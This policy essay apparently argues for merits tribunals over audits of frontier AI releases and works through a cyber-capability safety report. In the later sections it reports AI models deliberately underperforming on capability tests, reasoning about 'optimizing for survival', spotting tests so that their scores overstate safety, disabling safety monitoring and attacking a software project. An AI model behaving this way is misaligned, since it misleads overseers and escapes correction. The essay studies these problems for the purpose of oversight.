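| The developer skipped a test it had promised, and a later test finds no danger | Fails | Allow, and leave the broken promise to a fine |

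The second row roughly describes METR's review of the research section. METR marked down Anthropic's evidence but used other evidence to reach the same conclusion, much as a tribunal with an open record would affirm a correct but badly reasoned decision. METR therefore went further than a pure audit. But it asked only whether the risk was very low, not whether Anthropic should have released the model, which had already been on sale for weeks when METR finished its first 2026 review.

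Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge a company against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own rules, and to choose their own measures instead of only validating the company's. This would catch a developer whose limit of ten was far above other developers' limits, but it would not help much if the whole industry had set its limits too high.

Audits have advantages of their own. They can run every year without a dispute, and an auditor can get a missing safeguard fixed without anyone having to decide how much cyber risk society should accept. A merits reviewer has to make that decision, and needs a mandate from a legislature to do so.

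### Taking a safety report apart

If a law made the release of GPT-5.3-Codex reviewable on the merits, the tribunal would probably start with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, and work through it in five steps.

A tribunal would first examine the threshold. OpenAI defines high cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". A tribunal applying a statutory test of serious risk might find this definition too narrow. A model that could only break into badly defended networks could still do a great deal of harm, for example to a hospital running ten-year-old software.

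The next step is to examine the three tests OpenAI used. The model reached the company's threshold on all of them. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks. OpenAI counted an attack as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, so a model with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still complete an attack about 81% of the time. This is a sensibly cautious way to detect a dangerous ability, but it gives little information about how reliable the ability is.

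In another test, the model scored 90%, but OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. Depending on the results of the other six, the full score could have been from about 77% to 92%. An auditor might only note the omission, while a tribunal could ask OpenAI to run the missing challenges.

Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model succeeded in 86% of runs on its simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a harder test of long, multi-stage operations. OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had high capability but chose to treat it as if it did. A tribunal would probably accept that choice, because OpenAI resolved the doubt against its own interest.

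The third step is to review the safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and required heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. Logged-in users could use the advanced capabilities by default. The tribunal would want to know how often a determined attacker gets past these defences and ask for the internal safeguards report that the published version summarises.

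A tribunal would also have to deal with the dispute over autonomy. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, yet its safety report describes the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The two statements may be compatible, because a model could improve at sustained hacking without reaching the level of autonomy that the framework was meant to cover. The tribunal could ask an OpenAI engineer to explain both statements.

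The fourth step is to estimate the risk that remains. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a year try to use the model for a serious attack, and the safeguards stop 99% of them. Ten get through, and each has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the safeguards stop only 95%, 50 people get through and the expected loss is $500 million.

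The tribunal's last step would be to compare the developer's decision with the alternatives. OpenAI released the model after its internal Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Suppose that limiting the model to vetted customers would cut the number of would-be attackers to 100, but would cost honest users $300 million a year in lost benefits. If the safeguards stop 99% of attackers, vetting would prevent only $90 million in expected losses, so general release is better. If they stop 95%, vetting would prevent $450 million, so the tribunal should require it.

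The right decision in this example depends on whether the safeguards fail 1% or 5% of the time. A tribunal with limited time should probably spend most of it examining that failure rate, even if the developer's report has many more pages on the tests.

### How developers can pass without being safe

A developer that sets its own threshold can choose an easy one. SB 53 may encourage this, because a company can break only the promises it has made. If two developers' models each break into nine networks, the developer that promised to stop at five has broken the law, while the one that promised to stop at ten has not. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the law's floor low because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes. Minimum thresholds in the statute would rule out the weakest ones and still let developers set stricter ones.

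Vague promises help a developer for the same reason. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, and a merits tribunal could read safety frameworks the same way. A court deciding on a fine might instead read them in the developer's favor, since it usually gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt. A reviewer that decides only whether a model can be released can be stricter.

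Weak testing is harder to spot, because a low score can mean either that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. Anthropic admitted in its sabotage report that it had no confidence in one result for this reason. METR recommended training models further for some tests, to find out the most they can do. Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal as if the model had succeeded at the task, and other developers should do the same.

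A developer can also shop around for a favourable auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of passing an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can approach three auditors in turn, and publish only the first favourable opinion, has about a 66% chance of getting an unsafe model passed. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

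There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors check some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI audits differ in many ways, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign at random, but a regulator could at least choose the auditor and handle the payment.

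The model itself may also undermine a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replaying a scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the newer models may just be better at noticing tests.

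Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of all tests. If a later version recognises 95%, the figure falls to 0.5%. The new version looks four times safer, although it misbehaves just as often in real use.

Some models may hide what they can do. The safety research company Apollo Research told OpenAI that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities. In some cases, the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its use.

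Evidence from real use is more informative than another round of tests, which is one reason METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. A tribunal could require such monitoring as a condition of release and reconsider the case after three months. Three months would be too late for a model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week, so for the most dangerous models the tribunal should assume that a good test score overstates safety.

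### Developers' objections

Security is probably the most serious objection. A reviewer who knows how to defeat a model's safeguards is another person for a hostile state to hack or bribe. But reviewers do not always need the most sensitive details. METR found that the passages hidden from the public had little influence on its conclusions about sabotage. When reviewers do need such details, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read them at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. A merits reviewer would probably need them more often than METR did, because it has to judge whether the safeguards work.

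Developers can also fairly object that review is slow. METR's review of the sabotage report took three weeks from first draft to final version, and its review of the research section took about seven. At the current pace of releases, a full merits review of every model would be impractical. Ball favours assessing the whole company instead of one model at a time, as do Brundage and colleagues. Once a reviewer had examined a developer's safeguards and testing methods, it could concentrate on what was different about each new model. The reviewer's earlier conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change.

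Cost is another concern. Fortune (2026) reports the argument that extra staff, technology and review committees slow development and create a "moat" around established companies. OpenAI made a similar argument to California's governor in 2025. Cost is a good reason to exempt small developers, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do for their heavier duties, but not to exempt OpenAI.

The shortage of experts is harder to address. Even METR said it lacked relevant expertise in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia to cover all the necessary subjects. However, an expert who has audited a developer should not then hear an appeal about the same model, so each audit leaves fewer experts available to a tribunal. For the next few years, it might be better to assign most experts to audits and reserve full merits review for the few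 models that an auditor or regulator considers most dangerous.

The companies are open to outside scrutiny in principle. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that frontier developers be required to engage external evaluators and be accountable to the government, and OpenAI has asked California for a tougher law. But a company could support an evaluator that gives its opinion and still oppose a tribunal that can reverse the company's decision.

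### When self-assessment holds a developer back

Developers sometimes withhold a model because of their own safety assessments. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). No tribunal could have made that decision as quickly. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

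Self-assessment can also reveal things that nobody else would have found. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed the missing filters and raised its estimate of one kind of catastrophic risk from very low to low. The blogger thezvi had been sceptical of such reports, but says in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he changed his mind because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it did not have to.

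Neither case shows how a developer would behave if it had much more to lose by stopping. A company that expects to have a better model soon can accept a delay of a month or two. It would be harder to shelve a model that was a company's only chance of catching up with a rival.

Outside review could also make developers less candid. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own announcement that its agents had disabled safety monitoring. If a developer expects its honest reports to be used in lawsuits, its lawyers will want to remove the most useful parts. Aviation regulators often waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes, which reduces this problem.

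An AI law could do the same by letting a tribunal use a voluntarily disclosed test result to decide whether a model is safe to release, while barring the regulator from basing a fine on it. A developer would then risk losing its permission to release the model if it disclosed a bad result, and would risk a fine as well if it hid the result.
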